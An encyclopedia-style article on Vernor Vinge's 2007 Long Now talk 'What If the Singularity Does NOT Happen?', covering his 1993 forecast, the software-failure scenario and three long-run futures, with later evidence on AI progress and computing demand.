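# Vernor Vinge's 2007 talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

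## The 1993 forecast and the occasion of the talk

Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer, gave the talk "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" on 15 February 2007 at the Cowell Theater in Fort Mason Center, San Francisco. It was part of the Long Now Foundation's public series, Seminars About Long-term Thinking. The foundation encourages people to think in spans of ten thousand years; it is building a clock designed to run that long and writes its dates with five digits ("02007"). Vinge (1944–2024) had taught at San Diego State University until 2000 and had won Hugo Awards for novels set in very distant futures. By 2007 he was best known for the idea that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, an event he called the Singularity. In the talk he asked how human history might go over tens of thousands of years if that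 event never comes.

Vinge posted the text and diagrams of his talk on his university web page as *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), and these notes are the primary source for his argument. Stewart Brand, the seminar's host, wrote a summary of the evening for the foundation's page, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). It includes some things Vinge said but did not write down, though the wording is mostly Brand's.

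### What Vinge meant by the Singularity

The talk notes open by defining the Singularity as the event in which people "create (or become) creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". Vinge thought this could plausibly happen fairly soon, and that what lies beyond it is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In notes for a later talk at an AI conference, Vinge (2010) explained that this is because the leading players afterwards would have an intelligence beyond ours, which no earlier change, such as farming or the Industrial Revolution, had brought about.

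Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he told an audience of programmers that he meant a place where the rules change profoundly, not that anything must become infinite. What follows such a change, he said, is harder to know than the results of earlier advances.

Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity, so fast progress alone does not meet his definition. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, read him as still thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge wrote, the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". The novelist Bruce Sterling, who spoke in the same Long Now series three years before Vinge, quoted that line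 in *The Singularity* (2004) and remarked that it sounded like a great description of the present. The 2007 talk is about a century of this kind, full of new gadgets but with nobody more intelligent than a human being.

Vinge's reasons for expecting the event are in the 1993 essay. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity;
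- links between computers and users so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved along what Vinge called an "amazingly steady curve" for decades. He saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough.

Vinge expected a break and not just more progress because he thought greater-than-human minds would speed up progress itself. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, with each variation tested in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds greater than ours would run such experiments faster still, and could use them to design even better minds. Vinge took this idea from the statistician I. J. Good, who had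 argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge also did not think governments could hold the process back. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, so a country that forbids such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first.

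### The forecast and its dates

Vinge presented the essay at VISION-21, a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and held in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The abstract predicts that "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era will end soon afterwards. The body of the essay makes a stronger claim. Based largely on the hardware trend, Vinge writes that he believes "the creation of greater than human intelligence will occur" in the next thirty years, and he clarifies in brackets, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

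Vinge added the clarification because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Someone who predicts an event "thirty years from now" can repeat the forecast every year and never be wrong. Vinge named calendar years to avoid what he called "a relative-time ambiguity".

"This event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of the four routes. The dates do not refer to the creation of a machine that only equals a person, or to the moment when hardware becomes powerful enough. Seventeen years later, Vinge recalled saying that he would be surprised if the Singularity happened outside those years. He treated the creation of such minds and the Singularity as the same event. The upheaval that follows is strictly separate, but in 1993 he was wondering what the world would look like a month or two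 after the event, "or a day or two", so on his view the upheaval would hardly need its own dates.

The abstract's claim differs slightly from the body's, because people could have the means to build something without having built it. The periods also differ, because thirty years from March 1993 ended in March 2023, more than seven years before the 2005–2030 window closes. Vinge believed the thirty-year forecast and said he would be surprised by a date outside the window, but he attached no probability to either.

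The wording is the same in NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the printed proceedings of the symposium, and in the copy on Vinge's web page. One copy of a slightly revised version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits the abstract, including its famous opening line, but keeps the bracketed clarification that gives the dates.

It is less clear how he arrived at 2005 and 2030, because the essay contains no calculation. The closest it comes is an estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop on thinking machines agreed with it. Counted from 1992, the estimate gives a range of 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's own. But he also expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts, and he concluded that self-aware machines would come only after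 hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. If hardware matched the brain only near the end of Moravec's range, a software delay would push the event past 2030. The forecast therefore depends on the software not taking too long, which progress in hardware cannot guarantee. Vinge knew this, and the essay includes a short passage on how the Singularity might fail.

### Why a seminar on the long term needed other futures

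A Singularity within a few decades is an awkward premise for a lecture series about the next ten thousand years, because nobody can plan for events beyond it if they are unimaginable. Brand describes Vinge's problem as how to say anything useful at such a seminar. The foundation's introduction to Sterling's 2004 lecture in the same series had already raised the difficulty, beginning with the worry that accelerating technology makes long-term thinking look "either impossible or irrelevant". Sterling responded by attacking the idea of the Singularity, which he called an end-of-history notion that was showing its age. Vinge still thought the event likely, so he needed a different answer.

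Vinge answered that long-term thinking is impractical, "almost by definition", if the Singularity comes, but that planning beyond the next fifty years "could have great practical importance" if it does not. Fifty years from the talk is 2057, well past the end of the forecast window, and by then the absence of superhuman minds would be hard to overlook.

The argument applies even to someone who expects the Singularity. Suppose a person gives it four chances in five. Plans for the year 2500 will then probably be useless, but they may matter enormously if the Singularity does not happen, and nobody knows beforehand whether it will. Since planning that far ahead has value only in a future without a Singularity, it makes sense for that person to plan for such a future.

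In the first branch, a foundation concerned with the next ten millennia has very little to do about the later ones, because the work of shaping the Singularity falls in the decades before it. One might object that Vinge gives up too much here, since people who expect superhuman minds can still influence how those minds arrive, and that could affect everything afterwards. He acknowledged this elsewhere. In 1993 he compared humans to people who set off an avalanche and can still choose where to start it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he asked what could make the bad versions of the Singularity less likely, and he preferred a transition that takes years to one that finishes within hours.

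### Scenario planning

The talk's method comes from "Possible Futures for Software", a lecture Vinge gave on 15 April 2005 at the annual technical conference of USENIX, an association of computer systems engineers and researchers. Under the opening heading "Defending against Futurology Foolishness", he advised listeners not to accept a trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or a single grand projection. They should work out a variety of credible scenarios, watch for the symptoms of each, and use the warning to seize opportunities or perhaps to prevent the future in question. This technique is called scenario planning, and Vinge pointed to the future of oil prices and to the founders of the Global Business Network (GBN), a consulting firm that specialised in it. Brand, who hosted the 2007 talk, was one of those founders.

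Vinge told the programmers that the method "does not cover the space of all surprises". He hoped only that it would leave people more flexible than "betting the farm on one vision of the future" would.

The USENIX lecture shows how he applied it. He took Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and considered three things that could happen to this exponential growth. It could collapse if a disaster such as an electromagnetic pulse destroyed the chips on which everything depends. It could level off, leaving programmers to live with old software forever. Or it could continue long enough to produce the Singularity. In a fourth scenario, which did not depend on how hardware progressed, governments use computing to enforce the law everywhere. Phil Hollenback, a system administrator who covered the conference for OSNews in *USENIX 2005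 Unix in Southern California Day Three* (2005), explained this scenario as a government-owned section inside every microprocessor. He enjoyed the Singularity scenario but found it so fantastical that he was not sure anyone could draw useful conclusions from it. Vinge left the Singularity scenario out of his 2007 talk for a similar reason.

The 1993 forecast looks very much like the thing Vinge told programmers not to buy, since he based it largely on a hardware trend and many readers took it as a single grand projection. But the 1993 essay also lists symptoms to watch for on the way to the Singularity, such as automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs. By 2005 he was presenting the Singularity as one of four scenarios and as "a little extreme", though he still ranked it the most likely of those that were not disasters.

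That September, at the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge showed a slide headed "What if the Singularity doesn't happen?" It listed two possibilities: software fails to keep up with hardware, or a catastrophe intervenes. The Long Now talk developed from the first possibility.

### Ground rules and plan of the talk

Two assumptions limit the futures that Vinge considered in 2007. The first is that nobody ever invents faster-than-light space travel. He gave no reason for this assumption, but it means that people can reach other stars only slowly, so for a long time whatever happens to the Earth affects nearly everyone. The second is that civilization avoids the many plausible disasters that could end it soon. For those, Vinge referred his audience to *Our Final Hour* (2003), a book by the astronomer Martin Rees, and said he would try to look at futures without a Singularity "that might still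 be survivable". One of his three long-run scenarios, however, ends in a nuclear war that destroys civilization. He acknowledged this lapse in the notes and said he wanted to stress that such dangers were "still out there".

Vinge starts from a scenario in which software never exploits better hardware, progress in computing stalls, and machines with human-level intelligence do not arrive. He calls the early years of this period the Age of Failed Dreams. If humanity survives the century, he sees three broad paths out of it. In A Return to MADness, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War comes back and ends in war. The Golden Age is a peaceful human civilization that lasts for thousands of years, and The Wheel of Time is a long alternation of collapse and recovery. Nobody can predict which path humanity will take, or how bad a collapse would be, because it has only one planet's history to learn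 from. Vinge's main remedy is to create more such histories through self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth. The first practical step is to make launches into orbit at least ten times cheaper.

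## How the Singularity fails: the Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's starting scenario, the Singularity fails because programmers never figure out how to "do the software" or, in his more mystical phrasing, "find the soul in the hardware". The failure does not depend on a catastrophe, a ban or a law of physics. Vinge called this explanation plausible, and almost everything else in the scenario follows from it.

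### From failed software to stalled hardware

In this future, software creation remains a branch of engineering, in which people specify a system and build it step by step. Better hardware leads them to attempt larger projects, which fail more and more spectacularly. Eventually no amount of money can disguise a failure, and the customer can only walk away. Brand's summary, unlike the notes, gives some precedents: billion-dollar projects that never ran at the FBI, in air traffic control and at the IRS, the American tax agency. Vinge expected the worst accidents in fully automatic systems. He noted that human flight controllers occasionally run aircraft into each other, but a single bug could make a dozen collide at once.

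If nobody can properly exploit more advanced hardware, demand for it falls and manufacturers slow their schedules for improving it. Vinge wrote that Moore's law then fails "in effect", possibly with no physical barrier in sight. People who predict the end of Moore's law usually cite a physical limit instead, since transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms.

Basic research in materials science then stagnates, partly because it depends on new generations of computers. This makes the slowdown harder to reverse, because if demand recovered twenty years later, manufacturers would lack the science that better computers would have supported.

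Progress stalls last in simple, highly regular structures such as data storage, presumably because a designer can repeat one small unit many times without managing much complexity. People end up with extraordinarily good audio-visual entertainment and very large databases, but no software to exploit the data properly. By then few are surprised that strong AI, meaning machines with a person's general intelligence, has not arrived. Nanotechnology's general assemblers, which would build almost anything from molecules, do not arrive either, because they would need something like AI to succeed.

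The weakest step in the argument is from failed projects to falling demand. The projects Brand names failed while chips were still improving on schedule, so even very expensive failures don't necessarily reduce demand for hardware. Vinge had conceded in 1998 that some disasters like these would also happen on the way to the Singularity. Demand would fall only if most new uses of better hardware disappointed, including the modest ones. Bad software can even raise demand for a time, since people buy faster machines to run bloated programs at the old speed.

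### What a slowdown would be like

Vinge illustrated the early years with a scene from 2040, a decade after the forecast window closes, in which elderly nerds wander around their retirement homes asking where the Singularity is.

Vinge saw some comfort in this future, partly because a slowdown would give people time to begin catching up on missed insights. Edelson's Law, which he credited to Steve Edelson, states in its 2007 wording that the number of important insights that people are *not* making increases exponentially with time. Vinge's explanation was that technology advances too fast for merely human minds to keep up. Counting pairs of research results shows how the backlog could grow. A thousand results form about 500,000 pairs, and two thousand form about two million. If results double every few years, the number of pairs roughly quadruples in the same time, while the number of people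 available to examine them grows far more slowly. Even in a slowdown, Vinge suspected, bioscience databases would fill faster than anyone could analyze them.

There might also be time to redo a century of "really crummy software" cleanly, though Vinge doubted it ("Yeah, right").

On the other hand, Vinge thought humanity's chances of surviving the century might become more doubtful. Environmental and resource threats would remain, as would the threat of war. Brand's summary describes the environmental stress as something a Singularity might have cured. Vinge worried most about nuclear war. He thought that fear of nuclear terrorism, though justified, had distracted people from what he called the narrow passage of 1970–1990, when tens of thousands of weapons might have been used within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision.

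### How the argument changed after 1993

The 1993 essay already contained a failure scenario, but with different causes. Vinge mentioned the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against the practicality of thinking machines. He also reported that a minority at the 1992 workshop on thinking machines conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If so, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Closing that gap would take about 33 doublings, so at one doubling every two years, hardware would catch up in the late 2050s, long after Vinge's window.

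If any of these critics were right, he wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. They would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further. In this version, the failure to create machine intelligence stops hardware progress by limiting chip design, rather than by reducing customer demand.

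The version based on software appeared five years later. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and thirteen did. Hardly any of them defended the conservative view that machines might never even equal people, so Vinge sketched it himself in his replies. He asked readers to pretend that it was 2050, that nothing had happened, and that they had to explain why this was obvious all along. He thought the most likely barrier was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the underlying hardware. Analysts in 2050 would see the Y2K problem, the feared failure of programs that stored years as two digits, as only the first famous case of large systems being "nibbled to death by rats". In the same replies, Vinge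 wrote that people in one of his fictional universes look back on our time as the "era of failed dreams", close to the name he used in 2007.

When Vinge annotated the 1993 essay in 2003, he wrote that its passage on failure had missed what he now considered the strongest argument against the Singularity. Even with enough raw hardware, people might be unable to organize the parts to behave in a superhuman way. In that case, software engineering would not be up to the job, and nobody would master the biological models that might allow the "teaching" or "embryonic development" of machines. He called Murphy's Counterpoint "semi-whimsical" and advised readers to watch progress with large software projects and in applying biological methods to massively parallel systems.

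Vinge developed this into the scenario "Legacy Software Forever" at the USENIX conference in April 2005. He suggested that either the hardware people might run out of inventiveness or the software people might hit a limit on the complexity they could manage. In the second case, poor software holds back physics and materials research, so hardware levels off. Programmers must choose between software archaeology and reinventing the wheel. That September, Vinge added falling demand to the argument, listing "Hardware demand not keeping up with Moore's Law" as a symptom. In the 2007 talk, demand falls first and research stagnates afterwards.

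### Murphy's Counterpoint in numbers

Vinge left Murphy's Counterpoint out of the 2007 notes, but it is the closest he came to explaining quantitatively why software might fail. If the maximum effectiveness of software equals the base-2 logarithm of hardware power, a machine with 2^10 units of power allows an effectiveness of 10, and one with 2^20 units allows 20. The hardware is 1,024 times as powerful, but the best possible software is only twice as effective. If hardware power doubles every two years, the figures are as follows.

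| Years from start | Hardware power | Maximum effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 10 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| 40 | about 1 billion | 30 |
| 60 | about 1 trillion | 40 |

Exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what software can do. The first doubling of effectiveness takes twenty years and the next takes forty.

The ratios depend on the choice of units, though every doubling of hardware adds the same amount to the score in any units. If the units were 1,024 times smaller, the first two machines would score 20 and 30, so the same improvement would multiply effectiveness by one and a half instead of two. It is also unclear what the scores measure. In 1998 Vinge called his formula "a bungle" because it gives no quantitative meaning to the effectiveness of software, and he said he was not claiming it as a true principle.

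Even if the rule holds, it does not prevent the Singularity while hardware keeps doubling. If superhuman intelligence needs an effectiveness of 30, the machines in the table reach it after forty years. For the Singularity to fail, hardware must stop improving too, and under the rule it might, because each doubling brings a smaller percentage gain. Doubling the hardware improves software that scores 10 by 10 per cent, software that scores 20 by 5 per cent, and software that scores 30 by about 3 per cent. At some point many customers would decide that the next generation of chips was not worth its price.

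In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), similarly suggested that most computing problems might eventually reach a point, as weather forecasting has, where linear improvements in performance require exponential growth in computation. Robb Lutton, a reader whose company had sold image-processing software to printers for thirteen years, replied that the software's speed had doubled about once a decade, not every two years, and that the biggest gains had come more from software development than from faster machines. His experience supports the idea that users gain much less than the hardware trend implies, but also suggests better software can make up some of the difference.

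### Other routes to superhuman intelligence

Failed software would not obviously close all four of the routes to greater-than-human minds that Vinge listed in 1993. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The Age of Failed Dreams begins as a plateau. A plateau lasts only if whatever blocks one route also blocks the others, for as long as people keep trying.

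Vinge's argument is strongest against artificial intelligence and weaker against using computers to improve human minds. Vinge had considered the latter very likely easier, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". A person who works closely with a computer supplies the judgment that the software lacks, so the software can be much less ambitious. The biological route seems even less dependent on large software projects, but Vinge added in 2003 that it too depends on better hardware, "although in an indirect way".

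The fall in demand for hardware therefore matters more than its place in the middle of the chain suggests. Even if programmers fail, researchers can still use better chips to improve human minds, but if chips stop improving, all four routes become harder. The scenarios that follow the Age of Failed Dreams last for thousands of years, though, and Vinge gave no reason why biologists could not make slow progress in that time with computers that never got more powerful.

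### The symptoms in late 2026

In 1998 Vinge proposed a test for telling the two futures apart. If the creation of large systems remained deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If designers of very powerful systems turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the Singularity was probably coming, and within ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. In 2005 Vinge listed neural networks among these methods, suggested that hardware might finally be powerful enough for them to fulfill their promise, and described programming as "an exercise in training/teaching". He expected such software to waste far more computing resources than even the most extravagant programmers of the day did, and he expected the source of the waste to be hard to find.

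This is close to how developers make today's leading AI models. They train a very large neural network on examples and feedback, using enormous amounts of computation, rather than writing out the rules by which it answers a question. They often cannot explain exactly how the result works. Engineers still build the surrounding systems, but the abilities come mainly from training. By Vinge's test, the evidence is against the Age of Failed Dreams.

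Speech recognition is a small example of this change. In the 2005 discussion of Quiggin's post, Matt McGrattan complained that computers had become several orders of magnitude faster since the late 1980s, yet usable speech recognition was still far off. He wanted to dictate to a computer without first training it on his voice. Ordinary phones can now do this using neural networks.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI labs. Vinge guessed in 2005 that mathematical proofs of a program's correctness would remain limited to "extremely-constrained applications", but *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. An earlier project of this type, the verification of the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.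 Vinge's guess now looks too pessimistic, though not entirely wrong, because the new proofs cover only particular properties, such as the absence of memory errors on inputs up to a set size. They do not establish that a large program does everything its users want, and Vinge thought that for the biggest projects nobody could even write down what that was.

*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Some other step, such as review, testing or deciding what to build, still limits output. This resembles the diminishing returns Vinge feared, but in the failure his talk describes, large systems do not run at all.

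Hardware demand has moved in the opposite direction from Vinge's scenario. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, including data centers, equipment, energy and long leases, according to a Bloomberg count cited by The Next Web (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. Companies would not spend this much if they had found no use for better chips, though it is less certain that the spending will pay for itself.

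### Whether demand could still fail

Spending on computing could fall even if the software works. Quiggin's 2005 argument depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose the price of computing halves. If use doubles, spending stays the same and the elasticity is one. If use triples, spending rises by half, but if use grows by only 50 per cent, spending falls by a quarter.

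If the elasticity is above one, computing takes a growing share of the economy as it gets cheaper, and the economy then begins to grow at the pace of Moore's law. If it is below one, computing's share shrinks. Computers do mostly what they did before, at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth fades away. Quiggin called this a knife-edge, because only a value very close to one allows growth to continue at its familiar rate of around 3 per cent a year. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one.

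Quiggin (2026) returned to the argument on 29 November 2026 in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, asking whether demand would grow fast enough to deliver the revenue that the owners of the largest data centers expect. Superintelligent agents might make AI grow so fast that it takes over the economy. Alternatively, AI might transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected. Society would still benefit greatly, but most of the money invested in data centers would be lost and the boom would come to "a shuddering halt". Quiggin found the second outcome a bit more plausible at the moment, but added that no one can tell for sure.

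His 2005 review of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, reprinted below the new introduction, contains a good example of such uneven progress. The book took six weeks to reach him by post from the United States, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one by steamship, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes.

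Quiggin linked his judgment to a chart of spending on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies usually charge. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, reported that token prices had fallen 13-fold in a year and that spending through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, was now flat. He concluded that the elasticity was approaching zero. But flat spending while prices fall implies an elasticity of about one, which is Quiggin's knife-edge. If the elasticity were zero, use would not respond to price, and spending would fall as fast as prices did. Kedrosky acknowledged that OpenRouter covers only a small part of the market.

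In *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) cited contrary figures from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. Among the firms in Ramp's panel, token use had risen to 11.1 times its earlier level and spending to 4.7 times. If falling prices alone had caused this, the elasticity would be well above one. But models also improved, and more people learned to use them, so neither set of figures isolates the effect of price. Tunguz left open whether the extra use would pay for the data centers.

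An elasticity of one might not be enough to keep the boom going. It would keep revenue level, but the companies building data centers have borrowed and spent expecting revenue to rise steeply. If it does not, they will order fewer advanced chips, and manufacturers may slow their improvement schedules even with no physical barrier in sight, as Vinge described. The later steps of his chain would be weaker, however, because materials scientists could keep using existing AI models to look for better hardware while the industry waited for customers.

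## Three long futures without a Singularity, and Vinge's remedy

Vinge drew one diagram of the human past and one for each of three futures that might follow the Age of Failed Dreams.

### How the diagrams work

The diagrams cover about 50,000 years on either side of the present, but they have no time axis. Vinge plotted technology against population instead, which he thought suited to picturing the whole human era as "a single long now". According to Brand's summary, the vertical axis shows the power of humanity's largest single power source, and the horizontal axis shows the number of people. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the value by ten.

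The curve starts with 0.3 kilowatts of human power and fewer than 100,000 people. It passes one-megawatt steam engines at a population of a billion and ends in 2007 with power plants generating 13 gigawatts. Power grows about 43 million-fold, or 7.6 orders of magnitude. Population grows by nearly 5 orders of magnitude, using Bostrom's figure of 6.6 billion for the time of the talk. More than half of the rise in power, measured in orders of magnitude, came after the population reached a billion, which Bostrom dates to 1835. The curve has no time axis, so it doesn't show that this last stretch took less than two centuries.

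Vinge said the Black Death makes "barely a nick" in the curve. If the plague killed a quarter of the world's people, it would move the curve left by about 0.12 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 0.75 ≈ −0.12) on a diagram nearly 5 orders of magnitude wide. The largest power source of the time would not have changed. Vinge concluded that humans look like "a steady sort" in the big picture, though he added that we may not have seen the whole story. Some of this steadiness comes from the logarithmic scale, on which the death of half the people alive in 2007 would move the curve by only 0.3 of an order of magnitude.

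Vinge also related the vertical axis to destructive potential. He warned that an extreme move up, or to the right into very large populations, would probably be disastrous for civilization on Earth.

### A Return to MADness

In the first scenario, environmental stress drives nations back to nuclear confrontation and mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side deters the other by remaining able to destroy it even after being attacked. Deterrence fails on one "bad afternoon". The line on the diagram runs back to the left across the top, because population collapses while technology is still near its peak. In Brand's summary, the war returns humanity to the Stone Age, and the survivors dwindle to extinction.

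Vinge called a return to MAD "very plausible" and thought that, together with environmental stress, it could very plausibly kill civilization. He argued that strategists keep raising the level of damage they consider acceptable, and that very smart people then spend enormous resources making sure even greater destruction is possible. He could think of no other threat where "our genius is so explicitly aimed at our own destruction".

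The war is more plausible than the extinction that would follow it. Vinge was skeptical of two well-known warnings from the 1980s, Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth* and the "nuclear winter" calculations, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, although he considered the effects of a maximum exchange very uncertain. Bostrom thought an all-out war between Russia and the United States was unlikely to cause extinction. Humanity also grew from fewer than 100,000 people with only muscle power, a starting point shown at the lower left of Vinge's diagram. The survivors' descendants would die out only if something else, such as a ruined climate, held them back. Otherwise they might recover, and the war would be the first collapse in The Wheel of Time.

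### The Golden Age

Vinge offered the second scenario to balance the pessimism of the first. The population declines peacefully and settles near 3 billion, and eventually everyone has a high standard of living. Over the longest period, power and population both increase somewhat. The fall from 6.6 to 3 billion moves the curve left by 0.34 of an order of magnitude, nearly three times as far as the Black Death did, because the diagram shows only the size of a decline and not whether it came from smaller families or mass death.

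Vinge was optimistic because people can change quickly, sometimes within a single generation. He wrote that people with hope, information and communication soon start behaving "with wisdom exceeding the elites", and that the internet strengthens this tendency even if no Singularity follows. In his summary, Brand called education the "magic ingredient" and cited Wikipedia as an early example of the tolerance and wise self-interest that would spread. These trends are encouraging, but they are weak grounds for expecting thousands of years of peace, and Vinge did not say what would keep them going.

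The scenario resembles one in *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*, by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent. Vinge had already cited Stent in his 1993 essay, which predicts that if hardware levels off and nothing ever wakes up, the result "would likely be seen as a golden age" and would also be an end of progress. The term then covered the whole outcome without a Singularity, but by 2007 Vinge applied it only to the most hopeful of three futures. The 1993 passage does not consider the talk's main question, whether civilization would survive such a period.

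Vinge also differed from Stent on the end of progress. In his version, people have thousands of years to clean up after Edelson's Law by working through the insights that earlier generations missed, so discovery could continue long after computers stopped improving. Stent had allowed for one exception. Vinge noted in 1993 that, according to Stent's book, the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break its projections.

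For this scenario and most of the others, Vinge suggested a policy of research on extending healthy life. He thought this might be among the most important work for long-term safety, because "[Young] Old People are good for the future of Humanity". People who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about that time, and eventually some of them would also remember the distant past. Vinge compared this to the advantage that the earliest humans may have had from tribe members aged 35 to 65, who were very old for the time.

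The obvious worry is that a society full of old people would stagnate. Vinge replied that people worry about this because they have known only old people in decline, and that nobody knows what very old people with young bodies and minds would be like. But that ignorance also weakens his own case, since a ruler who stays healthy for 500 years might care about the future and still refuse to give up power. Vinge later listed the long-term effect of "lots of young old people" among the serious questions that nobody can answer.

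### The Wheel of Time

In the third scenario, the Earth is dynamic and human technology can cause terrible destruction, so even with the best planning, an enormous disaster eventually happens and civilization "falls (or staggers)". It then recovers, until the next disaster. Vinge asked how much population and technology each cycle would destroy and how long it would last. His diagram can show the losses but not the duration, because it has no time axis.

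Vinge found few references on the subject and said he would like to see more and better ones. In *The Challenge of Man's Future*, Harrison Brown doubts that industrial civilization could rise again after using up the easily mined ores, while Herman Kahn argues in *On Thermonuclear War* that a country could recover from a nuclear war. Both books deal mostly with a first recovery. Vinge's third reference was his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky*. He told the USENIX audience in 2005 that it takes place thousands of years after hardware and software stop advancing. In the novel, the people of most lasting importance are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers", who search old systems for lost tools.

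Vinge feared that The Wheel of Time was "much more plausible than The Golden Age". Brand reports the stronger claim that Vinge thought it the most probable of the three, but in the notes Vinge never ranks it against A Return to MADness.

### Could any of these futures last?

Bostrom independently developed a classification of long-run futures and circulated it in the year of the talk. His four families cover Vinge's scenarios quite well. A Return to MADness, as Brand describes it, falls under extinction, The Wheel of Time under recurrent collapse, and The Golden Age under plateau. The Singularity is one way of reaching the fourth family, posthumanity, and slow growth over a long period is another.

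Bostrom argued that recurrent collapse is unlikely to continue forever. It would require a "carefully calibrated" mechanism, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including ones that know what happened to their predecessors, but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in escape to a posthuman condition, the pattern eventually breaks with probability one, unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

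Suppose the chance is 5 per cent per cycle. The probability that the pattern survives *n* cycles is then 0.95 to the power *n*, which for 50 cycles is about 8 per cent. How much this matters over Vinge's 50,000 years depends on how long a cycle lasts:

| Length of one cycle | Cycles in 50,000 years | Chance that the pattern continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 50 | 8% |
| 2,500 years | 20 | 36% |
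| 5,000 years | 10 | 60% |
| 10,000 years | 5 | 77% |

With slow cycles, The Wheel of Time could easily span the whole diagram, though it would still end one day. The argument is much stronger against endless cycles than against a few. The 5 per cent could also change over time. Survivors who preserve what they learn may become less likely to go extinct, but the same knowledge should make escape more likely.

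Bostrom gave a plateau "a bit more staying power" because a civilization could in principle stop changing. His example is a very stable political system that uses surveillance and population control to preserve itself. Vinge's golden age instead has free, educated people with thousands of years of research ahead of them, and it is hard to see why they would never find a way to improve their own minds. Bostrom also counts very long life expectancy among the grounds for calling a condition posthuman, so Vinge's policy on aging could itself end the plateau.

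Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, similarly found it unlikely that civilization would stay broadly as it is into the distant future. They reasoned partly from astronomical processes over far longer periods than Vinge considered, but they also observed that ordinary trends, compounded over centuries or millennia, are likely to produce something very different from today's civilization.

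Vinge conceded much of this in the notes. He wrote that the worst cycle "could probably kill everyone on Earth", which is one of Bostrom's two ways out. He also thought it reasonable that at the far end of The Golden Age, 20,000 or 50,000 years from now, the species would become "something greater" even without the Singularity, which is the other way out. Since his definition of the Singularity includes people *becoming* creatures who surpass humans, this would look much like a very late and gradual Singularity.

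### More than one history to learn from

Vinge answered "Who knows?" to many of his questions about these futures, including how dangerous MAD is, which disasters are hardest to recover from, and how soon technology might give "irritable individuals" the power to kill everyone. Scenario planning helps, but he thought broad experience was better, though humanity has "essentially one experiment to observe".

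He compared the problem to choosing a diet. A person cannot learn the risks of different diets from one life, and parents may not be much help either. The Framingham study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, can provide guidance because it compares thousands of lives. Self-sufficient settlements away from the Earth would similarly provide many human histories to compare. In the very long run, thousands of settlements could exchange their experience by radio across the centuries.

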